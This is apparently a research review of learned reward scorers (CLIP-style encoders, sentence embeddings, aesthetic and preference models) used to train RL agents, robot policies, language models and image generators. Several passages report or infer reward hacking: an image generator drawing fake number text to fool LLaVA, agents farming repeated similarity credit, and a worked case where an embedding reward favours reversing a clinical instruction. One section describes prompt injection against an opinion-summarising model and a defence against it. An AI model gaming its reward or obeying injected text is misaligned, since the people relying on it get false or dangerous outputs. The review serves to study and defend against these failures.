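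The fine-tuned scorers had done well on held-out recordings. For Crafter, Pixl2R had a precision and recall of 0.98, meaning that 98% of the pairs it accepted were true matches and it accepted 98% of the true matches. (The F1 score reported for the same test, 0.76, is much lower than these figures imply, so one of them may be wrong or the team may have averaged them differently.) Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between this test and actual play to the unfamiliar situations that agents get into. But if true matches are rarer in play, there would be a gap even in familiar situations. If one in five held-out pairs is a true match, the precision and recall figures mean that the scorer accepts about 0.5% of the wrong pairs. At that rate, if only one moment in a thousand of actual play fulfils the instruction, about five in six rewards are false.

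### Why a false reward may cost more than a missing one

Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding wrong actions (false positives) harms learning more than failing to reward correct ones (false negatives). Their theory treats the encoder reward as an estimate h(s) of the reward still to come from state s, and compares it with V\*(s), the most reward an agent could get from s. An agent rewarded for reaching a wrong state has to go back and redo the instruction. It is further from the goal than h(s) suggests, so h(s) is higher than V\*(s).

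They then borrow a result on learning with such estimates, which splits the shortfall of a policy into two parts. One is the learning algorithm's own failure to find the best policy, which they set aside. The other is a bias from the estimate, with the upper bound

bias ≤ (1 − λ) · γ · (B₁ + B₂)

B₁ = E\*[ Σₜ (λγ)^(t−1) · (V\*(sₜ) − h(sₜ)) ]

B₂ = E[ Σₜ γ^(t−1) · (h(sₜ) − Ṽ(sₜ)) ]

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, with larger values giving the estimate less weight. Ṽ is the highest attainable value when the reward includes the estimate. E\* is the average over the states the best policy visits, and E is the average over the states the learning policy visits.

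Estimates that are too low raise B₁, while those that are too high raise B₂, which is harder to control because it depends on where the agent goes. An agent that follows one false reward may find more nearby and move further from the right path. The estimate h is "pessimistic" if, in every state, it is no higher than the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted h of the next state. In that case B₂ is never positive, and only B₁ remains.

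The proof does not cover the whole claim, because false negatives can also break this condition. Suppose h is right everywhere except at one state on the only route to the goal, where it is 0. It never overestimates, yet in the state just before, h is higher than the value the next step seems to offer. The theory therefore favours consistently low estimates and applies less to a scorer that misses some successes and catches others. It also compares upper bounds, and a higher bound does not necessarily mean slower learning.

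The experiments are better evidence, though they also have gaps. The first replaced the encoder with a simulated scorer that read the true game state. One version of the scorer left out some of the deserved rewards. The other gave all of them and added a small false reward of 0.1, once per place, across a given share of the map. Agents did worse with the false rewards. But few states deserve a reward, so a given share of the map contains far more places than the same share of those states, and the two kinds of error were probably not equally common.

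The second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and a different exploration bonus, RND. With the bonus alone, every run learned to reach the exit. When the scorer also gave small rewards for being near the right place, 73.3% of runs did. When it rewarded later instructions before the agent had completed the earlier ones, only 16.7% did. Agents in that setup kept walking left to a door they had no key for, because that was the last instruction on the list.

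Huang and colleagues count the bonus-only runs as a case of total false negatives, since the agents got no reward for following instructions. Missing these rewards did no harm only because the bonus kept the agents exploring. Without the bonus, agents never reached the exit when they got no instruction rewards, and always reached it when those rewards were perfect.

The team acknowledges several of the study's limits. Their tasks had extremely sparse rewards and long sequences of steps, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. In other settings, rewarding partial progress might help exploration. They tested only fixed lists of instructions, with no conditions or ambiguity. Their theory assumes that definite game states show when the agent has fulfilled an instruction, and they admit that it lacks a rigorous basis for scorers like ELLM-, which judge a stretch of play.

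### A threshold, a single payment and a discount

Their remedy, BiMI, reduces false rewards but misses more successes. The team computes similarity scores for a calibration set of recordings that fulfil their instructions, and uses these scores to choose a threshold q. During training, a trajectory earns nothing until its score reaches q. It then earns a single reward of 1, and the scorer moves on to the next instruction. The agent can no longer collect small rewards by staying near something that looks right.

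The last step is a discount for signals that fire too often. For each instruction l, the system looks at the agent's play in the previous round of training and computes p(l), the share of time steps at which the score reached q. The final reward for a trajectory τ is

r(τ, l) = max( 1[score(τ, l) ≥ q] − p(l), 0 )

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An instruction that seems fulfilled 2% of the time pays 0.98, and one that seems fulfilled 40% of the time pays 0.60. The form comes from mutual information, a measure of how much a trajectory reveals about which instruction the agent is following. A signal that fires whatever the agent does reveals little.

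The table gives the results for Pixl2R. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| CLIP with threshold and single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| CLIP with full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
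| Full BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, the score rose from 12.4 to 37.5, and most of the gain came from the threshold and the one-time reward. In Crafter, the full method lowered the score from 9.40 to 7.95. The agent must repeat actions such as drinking water to survive there, but the discount reduces the reward for frequent actions even when the agent is right to repeat them. The fixed list of instructions also suited Crafter poorly because it had nothing about responding to zombie attacks.

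BiMI made a harmful reward less harmful, but by itself it never beat the exploration bonus. Combining the two worked clearly better than the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge and slightly better in Minigrid, but much worse in Crafter.

### What the calibration guarantees

Huang and colleagues set α = 0.1, so a new trajectory that fulfils its instruction is guaranteed to reach the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − α, or 90%. This guarantee requires new successes to resemble those in the calibration set, so it may not cover an agent that succeeds in a way no expert did.

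The guarantee limits missed successes but not false positives, because the calibration set contains no failures. If the encoder gave trajectories that end with the blue pill the same scores as those that end with the red one, at least 90% of the wrong trajectories would pass too. Huang and colleagues add that the rule minimizes false positives, but the minimum is still high for a scorer that cannot separate success from failure.

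The paper's pseudocode also sets the threshold q at the wrong percentile. To let 90% of successes pass, q should be at about the 10th percentile of the calibration scores, but the pseudocode uses the 90th, which would reject about nine successes in ten. The same scorers accepted 95% to 98% of true matches on held-out recordings, which suggests that the team used the lower threshold at least there. If the training runs used the higher one, the gains came from a scorer that rarely gave a reward, and the guarantee does not apply to it.

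To limit false positives, a developer needs labelled failures. Setting the threshold above 95% of the scores of these failures lets about 5% of similar failures pass, though a policy in training may find new kinds of failure. *Pre-VLA* (2026), which describes a filter for robot actions, tunes its threshold on a validation set and reports both the invalid actions that pass and the valid ones rejected. One alternative tested in the paper rejected 33% of valid actions, which a count of false positives alone would not have shown.

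### Thresholds on a language model's verdict

By 2026, robotics teams were replacing the cosine score with multimodal language models that take a video as input and answer a question about it. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one to choose training examples for a robot arm. The arm's policy, π0.5, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Since real attempts take time and labour, a second model generates videos of what would happen if the robot took given actions. The scorer then accepts or rejects each generated attempt, and the policy learns to imitate the accepted ones, including any failures accepted by mistake.

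The scorer was Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model that can read images, fine-tuned on real attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures. Its input was 16 frames from each attempt and a question asking whether the robot had completed the task. Guo and colleagues checked its answers on 40 trajectories that they labelled by hand. When they asked for a plain yes or no, the model accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the trajectories it accepted were failures.

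They then read the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes" and counted an attempt as a success only if this exceeded 0.8. They report that false positives dropped significantly, but with only 18 failures in the sample, the size of the drop is uncertain. The stricter threshold also cannot recover the seven successes that the model had already missed, and it may reject more. Missed successes matter little here because the team generated 500 imagined attempts per task and could discard some good ones. They would do more harm to an agent that relies on the reward for guidance.

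The scorer can also correctly judge what a video shows when the video shows the wrong outcome. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded movements in the video model and compared the generated outcomes with the real ones. A version fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. If those videos looked convincing, no threshold on the scorer would have caught the errors. After the model was also trained on the robot's own attempts, many of which were failures, it showed false success in 1 of 20.

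After two rounds of training, the average success rate on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and scooping nuts, rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Imitating only the real successes reached 75.2%. The team did not test other thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the threshold.

### Predicting when a score is too high

A fixed threshold treats all high scores alike. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict which high scores are wrong. They too used imagined videos to choose training examples, but they also executed every candidate, so they knew how good each one really was.

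Their reward model encodes the imagined video with DINOv2-L, a frozen image encoder, and combines the result with the instruction and the planned actions. It predicts levels for task progress, goal correctness, object handling, safety and smoothness, plus an overall utility between 0 and 1. The data consists of 32,000 pairs of a simulated execution and an imagined video, and the labels come from the executions. After training the reward model, the team froze it and applied it to separate data to find its mistakes. They counted a case as a serious overestimate if the predicted utility was at least 0.58, the real utility was at most 0.42, and the gap was at least 0.20.

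The second model, the auditor, is a small network with about 25,000 parameters, trained to recognise such cases. Its inputs are the reward model's predictions, their uncertainty, and 20 simple measurements of the video, such as brightness and blur. For each starting situation, the system compares an existing short sequence of actions with four alternatives from the policy. The alternative with the highest predicted utility replaces the existing sequence only if its predicted advantage exceeds 0.15 and the auditor's estimated risk of overestimation is 0.50 or less.

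On 384 test situations, the reward model alone made 310 replacements, and 219 of them (71%) were worse than what they replaced. With both conditions in place, it made 111 replacements, and 59 (53%) were worse. The average utility of the selected sequences was 0.460 either way, because the conditions also blocked some good replacements. The auditor identified the serious errors fairly well. Of the 62 proposals it rated riskiest (a fifth of the 310), 14 were serious overestimates, compared with 1 of the 62 it rated safest.

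The effect on the trained policy was small. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, a robot policy, on 800 selected sequences and tested it on 40 simulated tasks, repeating the training three times. Success averaged 73.25% with the existing sequences, 74.78% with the reward model and the advantage condition, and 76.25% when the auditor was added. It averaged 75.65% when a simple logistic regression took the auditor's place and made the same number of replacements. On one of the four groups of tasks, success with the auditor was a point lower than with the existing sequences.

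The auditor gets its information about the video mostly from the reward model's predictions, so it shares the encoder's blind spots. It can still learn which patterns of predictions often accompany overestimation, which is useful as long as the candidates resemble those it learned from. Kong and colleagues do not establish how much new execution data the auditor would need when the models or candidates change. They also kept the candidates fixed, so no policy had a chance to learn to evade the auditor.

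They also tested the selection step on a real robot arm, using recorded videos instead of imagined ones, with 60 sets of five attempts each. The reward model alone chose an attempt that completed the task in 45 sets, compared with 47 for the audited version. The chosen attempt also avoided collisions and other faults in 35 sets with the reward model alone and in 42 with the audited version. In one set, the robot had to push a block across a line. The attempt with the highest predicted utility, 0.83, succeeded but hit an obstacle, and the auditor had rated its risk at 0.72. The system kept the existing attempt, which had a utility of 0.62 and a risk of 0.14 and pushed the block across without a collision.

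## Sentence embeddings as the reward for generated text

Developers who train language models often have an example of a good answer but no rule for recognising other good answers. They can use a frozen sentence encoder to embed both the example, called the reference, and the model's answer, then use the cosine similarity between the two embeddings as the reward. Four projects from 2025 and 2026 trained language models with this kind of reward or a similar one, and each had to correct the raw similarity. Their corrections do not fix one weakness, which is that current encoders often give a sentence a higher similarity to its negation than to its paraphrase.

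### From sentence pairs to a reward

Sentence encoders usually begin as language models trained to fill in missing words. Developers then train them on pairs of related texts (about a billion pairs for MPNet, a widely used encoder). This training is contrastive, like CLIP's, but matches text with text instead of with images. It has a similar weakness, because a batch seldom contains both a sentence and its negation, so training does little to separate their embeddings.

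*Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni et al., 2025) argues for the cosine reward by comparing it with two alternatives. ROUGE, an older measure of the wording an answer shares with the reference, takes little compute but encourages a model to memorise key terms. A language model acting as judge can assess meaning, but it is slow, needs a lot of compute, and may favour long answers. The cosine reward needs only one pass through a small encoder and can give credit to answers worded differently from the reference. Its score is also graded, so the policy gets a signal even when all its answers are imperfect.

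All four projects use group-based reinforcement learning, of which Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is the best-known form. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The original form of GRPO also divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the gap between two answers' rewards matters only relative to the other gaps in the group.

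### Similarities that run too high

Cosine similarities between text embeddings rarely come near zero. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports that the E5 family of encoders gave values between 0.6 and 1 to sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A raw cosine reward therefore scores good and bad answers within a narrow range, and other rewards can easily outweigh the differences between them.

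Pappone and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting a baseline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to questions from the Italian medical school entrance exam, with explanations by tutors as references. If v is the embedding of the model's explanation, g that of the tutor's, and b the average embedding of randomly chosen explanations, the reward is

R = 4 · ( cos(v, g) − cos(v, b) )

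The second term removes the reward for whatever v has in common with explanations in general. This resembles goal-baseline regularisation for the humanoid robot, but it also makes the formula favour explanations that are less typical than the tutor's own. For embeddings of length 1, the bracket equals v · (g − b), which is highest when v points along g − b rather than g. If c is the cosine between g and b, a copy of the tutor's text gets a reward of 4(1 − c), while the maximum is 4√(2 − 2c), which is more than 40% higher whenever c is positive. There may be no real text whose embedding reaches this maximum, and in practice the rewards stayed roughly between 0 and 1.

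Other rewards covered the correct final answer, the format and the presence of a reasoning section. Three language models then compared the explanations in pairs, and Pappone and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings. The model trained with the cosine reward reached 1554, compared with 1507 for ROUGE, 1481 for a language-model judge as the reward, and 1467 for the baseline model. Its 47-point lead over ROUGE corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Accuracy on reasoning questions was about 58% with all three rewards, so the advantage lies in the language models' preference for its explanations, and no human readers checked that preference.

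Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used a threshold instead. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. After a short phase of ordinary supervised training, the reward for an output with similarity s to its reference was

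R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ

where τ corresponds to the level the model had already reached. Outputs no better than that earn nothing, and the rest spread over the full range from 0 to 1. The formula never changes the order of two outputs above the threshold, so it cannot correct an encoder that ranks them wrongly.

In translation, average similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.72 and BLEU, a measure of shared wording, from 0.40 to 0.45. The rise in similarity is weak evidence of better quality, because the training rewarded similarity. A model trained by imitation on all the same data reached a BLEU of 0.60 but did worse on a test of Chinese reading comprehension. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the imitation model's translations won 59.2% of comparisons and the reinforcement-learning model's won 33.5%. For headlines, reinforcement learning won by 51.2% to 35.1%. Zhang and colleagues call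 these headlines "more human-preferred", although no people took part in the evaluation. They checked the encoder beforehand on a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence, and its scores followed the intended order.

### Repetition and hijacked text

Rewarding similarity causes a different problem when an agent acts over many steps, because the agent can repeat a step that scores well. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, trained language models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In these tasks the reward usually comes only at the end, so training penalises every step of a failed attempt, including the correct ones. Their method, SCPO, credits those correct steps by comparing them with a successful attempt at the same task.

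The scorer is a frozen cross-encoder, which reads two texts together and returns one similarity value, whereas a sentence encoder embeds each text separately. It compares every step of the failed attempt with every step of the longest successful one. A step earns credit only if its similarity M to some reference step exceeds a threshold and that reference step lies beyond all those already credited. The credit is then

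max(0, M − λ) / (1 − λ)

where λ sets how much a match has to exceed before it pays. Since each of the m reference steps can pay at most 1, a failed attempt can collect at most m units of credit, however long it continues. Xu and colleagues also keep this credit out of the overall score for the attempt, so a failure never counts as a success.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SCPO completed 93.7% of the household tasks, compared with a published 86.7% for GiGPO, the method it builds on. Without the rule against repeated credit, SCPO completed 90.1%. That 3.6-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 4.1 points with the rule. The drop was larger on some harder tasks, such as placing two objects, where success fell from 90.9% to 77.8%. The simulator determines success, so these results don't depend on human judgement, but nobody compared the individual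 credits with human ratings of progress. In preliminary tests on mathematics and code, SCPO brought no clear improvement. Xu and colleagues suspect that the cross-encoder cannot tell a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used an embedding reward to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model has to process. The model had to summarise several people's opinions on a policy question, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, in a statement that follows the majority. The attack replaced one opinion with an order to write something else. The reward compared the statement written under attack with one written without the attack. It used Pappone and colleagues' formula with a factor of 2, MPNet embeddings, and the average of 3,000 attack-free statements as the baseline.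 The model also earned 1 for matching the majority position and 1 for the correct format.

The full defence reduced the share of statements whose position changed under attack from 57.9% to 20.2%. Filtering out suspicious opinions and converting the others to a fixed format lowered it to 41.6%, and training with all three rewards produced the remaining reduction. These figures do not separate the effect of the similarity reward from that of the other two. When a frozen model with a calculator for counting opinions replaced the trained one, the share was 29.6%, so much of the gain probably came from counting correctly. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels determined each statement's position, again without a human check.

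### What text embeddings miss

Negation is the best-documented weakness of sentence encoders. Cao took pairs of sentences with human similarity ratings, used an automatic tool to add a "not" to the first sentence of each pair, and tested eight recent encoders. The first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 52% of cases where people had rated the original pair between 0.6 and 0.8, and still in about 23% where they had rated it above 0.8. In one example, nine encoders compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight encoders rated the negation as more similar, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

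Cao traces this partly to how researchers define similarity. The benchmark's rating scale is based mainly on whether two texts share a topic and its details, as a sentence and its negation do. An encoder can therefore do well on the benchmark and still be poor at detecting whether two texts agree.

MPNet has the same weakness. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, it gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". In Gudiño-Rosero's formula, the hoax sentence would earn about 0.06 more than the affirmation, assuming both are equally similar to the baseline. Many attacks on a consensus statement aim to reverse its position, but doing so barely changes the similarity reward. The 1-point reward for matching the majority protects the position instead, because it easily outweighs a gap of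 0.06.

The search benchmark NevIR pairs two documents that differ in a negation with two queries, one matching each document. The encoder MPNet ranked the documents correctly for both queries in 8.1% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored below chance because an encoder that ignores the negation tends to put the same document first both times, which is correct for only one of the queries.

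Antonyms cause similar errors, as the pair "real" and "hoax" shows. Multilingual encoders are trained to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so their scores are insensitive by design to which language a text is in. There is less evidence on numbers, swapped roles and length. CLIP has difficulty distinguishing who is eating whom, which suggests that sentence encoders may miss swapped roles too, but CLIP was trained on captions and sentence encoders on more varied text. A developer whose goal depends on a dose, a name or the length of an answer would need to test the encoder on minimal pairs, which differ only in that property.

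### An instruction and its reversal

Suppose a developer trains a model to restate clinical instructions in plainer words, with the original instruction as the reference. Zhang and colleagues' formula can turn the similarity of 0.9608 that Frias measured between "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" into a reward. With τ = 0.56, the average similarity of their translation model after its first phase, the reversed instruction earns

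(0.9608 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.91

and an exact copy earns 1. A faithful rewording could easily earn less than the reversal. The paraphrase in Cao's polar bear example, with similarities from 0.82 to 0.95, would earn between 0.59 and 0.89. Those values belong to a different sentence, so they only illustrate what could happen with the drug instruction.

What the policy learns from an output depends on the other outputs in the group. In a group of six, two might be off topic and receive a reward of 0, two might be faithful rewordings that receive 0.73 (a cosine of 0.88, which one of Cao's encoders gave the paraphrase), and two might be reversals that receive 0.91. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns these rewards into about −1.4, +0.5 and +0.9. Training then makes both the rewordings and the reversals more common, and the average reward rises.

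Later, when the policy stays on topic, a group might contain three rewordings and three reversals. The rewordings then get a value of −1 and the reversals +1, so training works against the faithful outputs. A gap of 0.01 between the two rewards would give the same values, so nearly equal scores do not weaken the training signal. Training would favor neither only if the scores were exactly equal. The policy might also learn that exact copies earn the most, which would be safe but would not make the instructions any plainer.

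Raising the threshold makes the problem worse. At τ = 0.95, the reversal still gets a reward of 0.22, while a paraphrase with any of Cao's similarities gets zero. Subtracting an average embedding would probably change little, because the instruction and its reversal share almost all their words and should be about equally close to the average.

### Observed and inferred reward hacking

Of the four projects, only Zhang and colleagues report that a policy exploited an embedding reward. Without a separate check on the language of the output, their model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, which they call reward hacking. But that run also rewarded BLEU, and the average similarity of its outputs fell from 0.56 before reinforcement learning to 0.23 at the end. If the encoder that supplied the reward also measured this similarity, the mixed text was not scoring highly by the end, and the run may simply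 have failed rather than exploited the reward.

They describe the language check in their remedy as a hard constraint, but it only adds 1 to the total reward when the language is consistent, and the rest of the total is 1.5 times the similarity reward. A mixed-language output therefore still gets a higher total than a consistent one if its similarity reward is more than 0.67 higher.

In SCPO, the success rate was lower without the rule against repeated credit, which is indirect evidence that agents were earning credit for repetition. Reward hacking through negation is only inferred from the blind spot, since none of the four projects reports a policy that learned to reverse the meaning of its reference. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could game their reward in unforeseen ways. But their experiments include a reward for the correct final answer, and Gudiño-Rosero's include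 one for the majority position. These rewards would discourage an outright reversal, so the experiments show little about what a similarity reward would do alone.

### Can a trained head repair the score?

The drug instruction and its reversal have slightly different embeddings, so a trained head could in principle separate them. Cao found evidence that frozen embeddings contain usable information about negation. Cosine similarity is a sum of products, one for each dimension of the two embeddings. Using sets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, Cao measured how much each dimension helps to rank the paraphrase above the negation. If v̄ₖ is the average contribution of dimension k, its new weight is

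wₖ = e^(a·v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(a·v̄ⱼ)

At a = 0 all dimensions count equally, and a larger a gives more weight to those that respond to negation. Cao reports significant improvements on both simple and complex negation tests without changing the encoder. The method keeps the ordinary weights for tasks that depend on topic, because emphasising negation can lose topic information. A reward has to check topic and negation together, so a developer might compute both scores and require each to be high. Nobody has yet shown that this still works when a policy trains against it.

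Sun and colleagues tested heads that learn from ordinary preference labels, varying the number of labelled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 45%. With few labels or many wrong ones, the heads matched or outperformed scorers built from whole language models. The labels came from another reward model, not from people, and the experiments did not test negation, so the results do not show that a head can repair a blind spot.

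For that, the developer would have to add labelled pairs of instructions and their reversals. The added data would also have to include faithful rewordings that contain "not", so that the head does not learn to penalise the word itself.

Sun and colleagues also averaged the scores of ten heads, which improved the results, though by less when the labels were accurate. Averaging is unlikely to help much with negation, because it mainly removes errors that differ between heads. All ten heads read the same embedding, so they tend to share errors that come from the encoder.

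A more direct fix is to retrain the encoder before freezing it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to move each sentence closer to its hedged versions and away from its negated ones. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while that of the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The retrained encoder still got only 40.6% of NevIR cases right, up from 8.1%, and its average score on a set of general search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8. The lower search score might matter less for a reward, which compares an answer with a known reference instead of searching a large collection.

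## Aesthetic and preference scorers that train image generators

A prompt such as "a photo of a cow" has no single correct picture to compare an output with, so developers of image generators often use scorers trained on people's opinions of pictures. Teams that trained generators on these scores between 2023 and 2026 usually got higher scores and sometimes better pictures, but they also got oversaturated colours and distorted objects. When another team used such scorers to adjust single pictures, the adjustments changed some people's apparent race or removed their clothing.

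### How the common scorers are built

The simplest scorer is the LAION aesthetic predictor. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a linear model on top of CLIP embeddings, trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks. The score of a picture x is w · e(x) + c, where e(x) is its embedding and w and c are learned from the ratings. The score depends only on the embedding's component along w, so two pictures with very different embeddings can get the same score. The predictor also ignores the prompt, so it doesn't penalize a beautiful picture for showing the wrong thing.

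PickScore and HPSv2 take the prompt into account. Both are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated pictures. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports training data of over 500,000 images for PickScore and 798,000 choices for HPSv2. PickScore's data came from a web app where anonymous users typed a prompt and picked the picture they liked better. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), annotators for HPSv2 ranked pictures made by ten generators, and image quality took precedence over the match with the prompt.

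ImageReward uses a different base model, BLIP. It combines features of the picture and the text before it produces a score, whereas CLIP embeds the two separately. Its developers fine-tuned it on 137,000 comparisons, for which annotators also rated each picture's fidelity, harmlessness and match with the prompt. All three scorers are reward models in the same sense as those for chatbots, but their base models are image-text encoders.

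### A generator that wrote the answer into the picture

Most of the generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Black and colleagues treated each step as a decision by the policy. The sampler adds a little randomness at every step, so the probability of each step is easy to compute, although that of the whole picture is not. Their method, DDPO, changes the weights in the direction

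Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt) · r(x₀, prompt)

where xₜ is the partly denoised picture with t steps to go and r is the score of the finished picture x₀. Steps that led to high-scoring pictures become more likely. The method needs only the score, so any scorer will do.

One scorer combined two frozen models. LLaVA described each generated picture, and BERTScore, which measures similarity between texts, compared the description with the prompt. Training with this scorer made pictures match prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" more closely, but it also unintentionally made them more cartoon-like.

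Black and colleagues report on their project page that when prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to draw text that loosely resembled the number, which fooled LLaVA. Nothing else checked the count, so a false description from LLaVA earned as much reward as the right number of animals. CLIP has the same weakness for written words, and in the 2025 handwriting test, LLaVA models only partly overcame it. With every reward Black and colleagues tried, including the aesthetic predictor, training for long enough destroyed any meaningful content in the pictures.

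### Gains on one score, losses on others

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the image generator Janus-Pro with different rewards for about 3,000 steps. The reward was HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a combination of the two, or ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Throughout training, they tracked scores that were not part of the reward.

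Training with HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of whether the right objects were present. Training with the detector or ORM did the reverse. PickScore and two other scores did not rise consistently under any reward. Training with both HPSv2 and the detector produced more moderate and steadier improvement, but kept some of HPSv2's side effects.

Training with HPSv2 produced images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while training with the detector and ORM led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. All four runs also produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. An object detector may recognise a racket even if its frame is bent, so training on the detector's score does little to correct the distortion.

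Hong and colleagues measured this blind spot with 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, but human judges saw distortions in only one of them. For each pair, a scorer received 1 point if it rated the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
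| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward (added by Hong and colleagues) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, guessing gives 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.035. The result for HPSv2 is indistinguishable from chance, but the result for the aesthetic score is more than two standard errors below chance. On these pairs, training a generator on the aesthetic score would push it slightly towards distortion.

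Scorers with similar accuracies can also have different faults. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs, so they mostly give the generator no signal about distortion. When their scores did differ, the clean picture scored higher about three times in four. HPSv2 never tied, so it always gives a signal, but on this test it scored the distorted picture higher almost half the time. In one pair, with the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 scored the clean picture 0.227 and the distorted one 0.290, while ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0.

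### A reward for realism

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is another frozen scorer. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and computes

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

from the probabilities of the two answers. Hong and colleagues did not change the model's weights. They improved the question automatically, using about 200 labelled samples. In each round, a language model looked at pictures that the current question had got wrong, suggested what was missing and rewrote the question, and the best-scoring versions went on to the next round. The first version asked simply about artifacts that look unrealistic. A later one mentioned irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and told the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

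If the samples used for this tuning overlap with the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is inflated. The training runs are a more independent test. In these runs, Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of the earlier rewards and had GPT-4o rate the realism of pictures generated from a separate set of prompts.

| Reward used in training | 1B model, alone | 1B model, with ArtifactReward | 7B model, alone | 7B model, with ArtifactReward |
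|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, but it somewhat reduced beauty when the reward included HPSv2. For example, adding it to HPSv2 alone lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic rating of the 7B model from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less vivid.

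The table also shows that ordinary rewards don't always make pictures less realistic. Each of them raised the small model's realism even without ArtifactReward, despite the distorted objects. The larger model, which started from a better level, became less realistic only with HPSv2 or the detector alone. GPT-4o supplied the ratings, so they may also reflect its biases. ArtifactReward still ranked 39 of the 202 pairs wrongly, and a longer training run might exploit such errors.

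### Opposite biases in HPSv2 and PickScore

HPSv2 and PickScore have the same base model and similar training data, yet they can shift a generator's outputs in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues found this in image inpainting, where a model fills in a masked part of a picture. For each prompt, they generated 16 candidates and used a scorer to pick the best and the worst. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to make the best candidate more likely relative to the worst. They repeated this for nine scorers and two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

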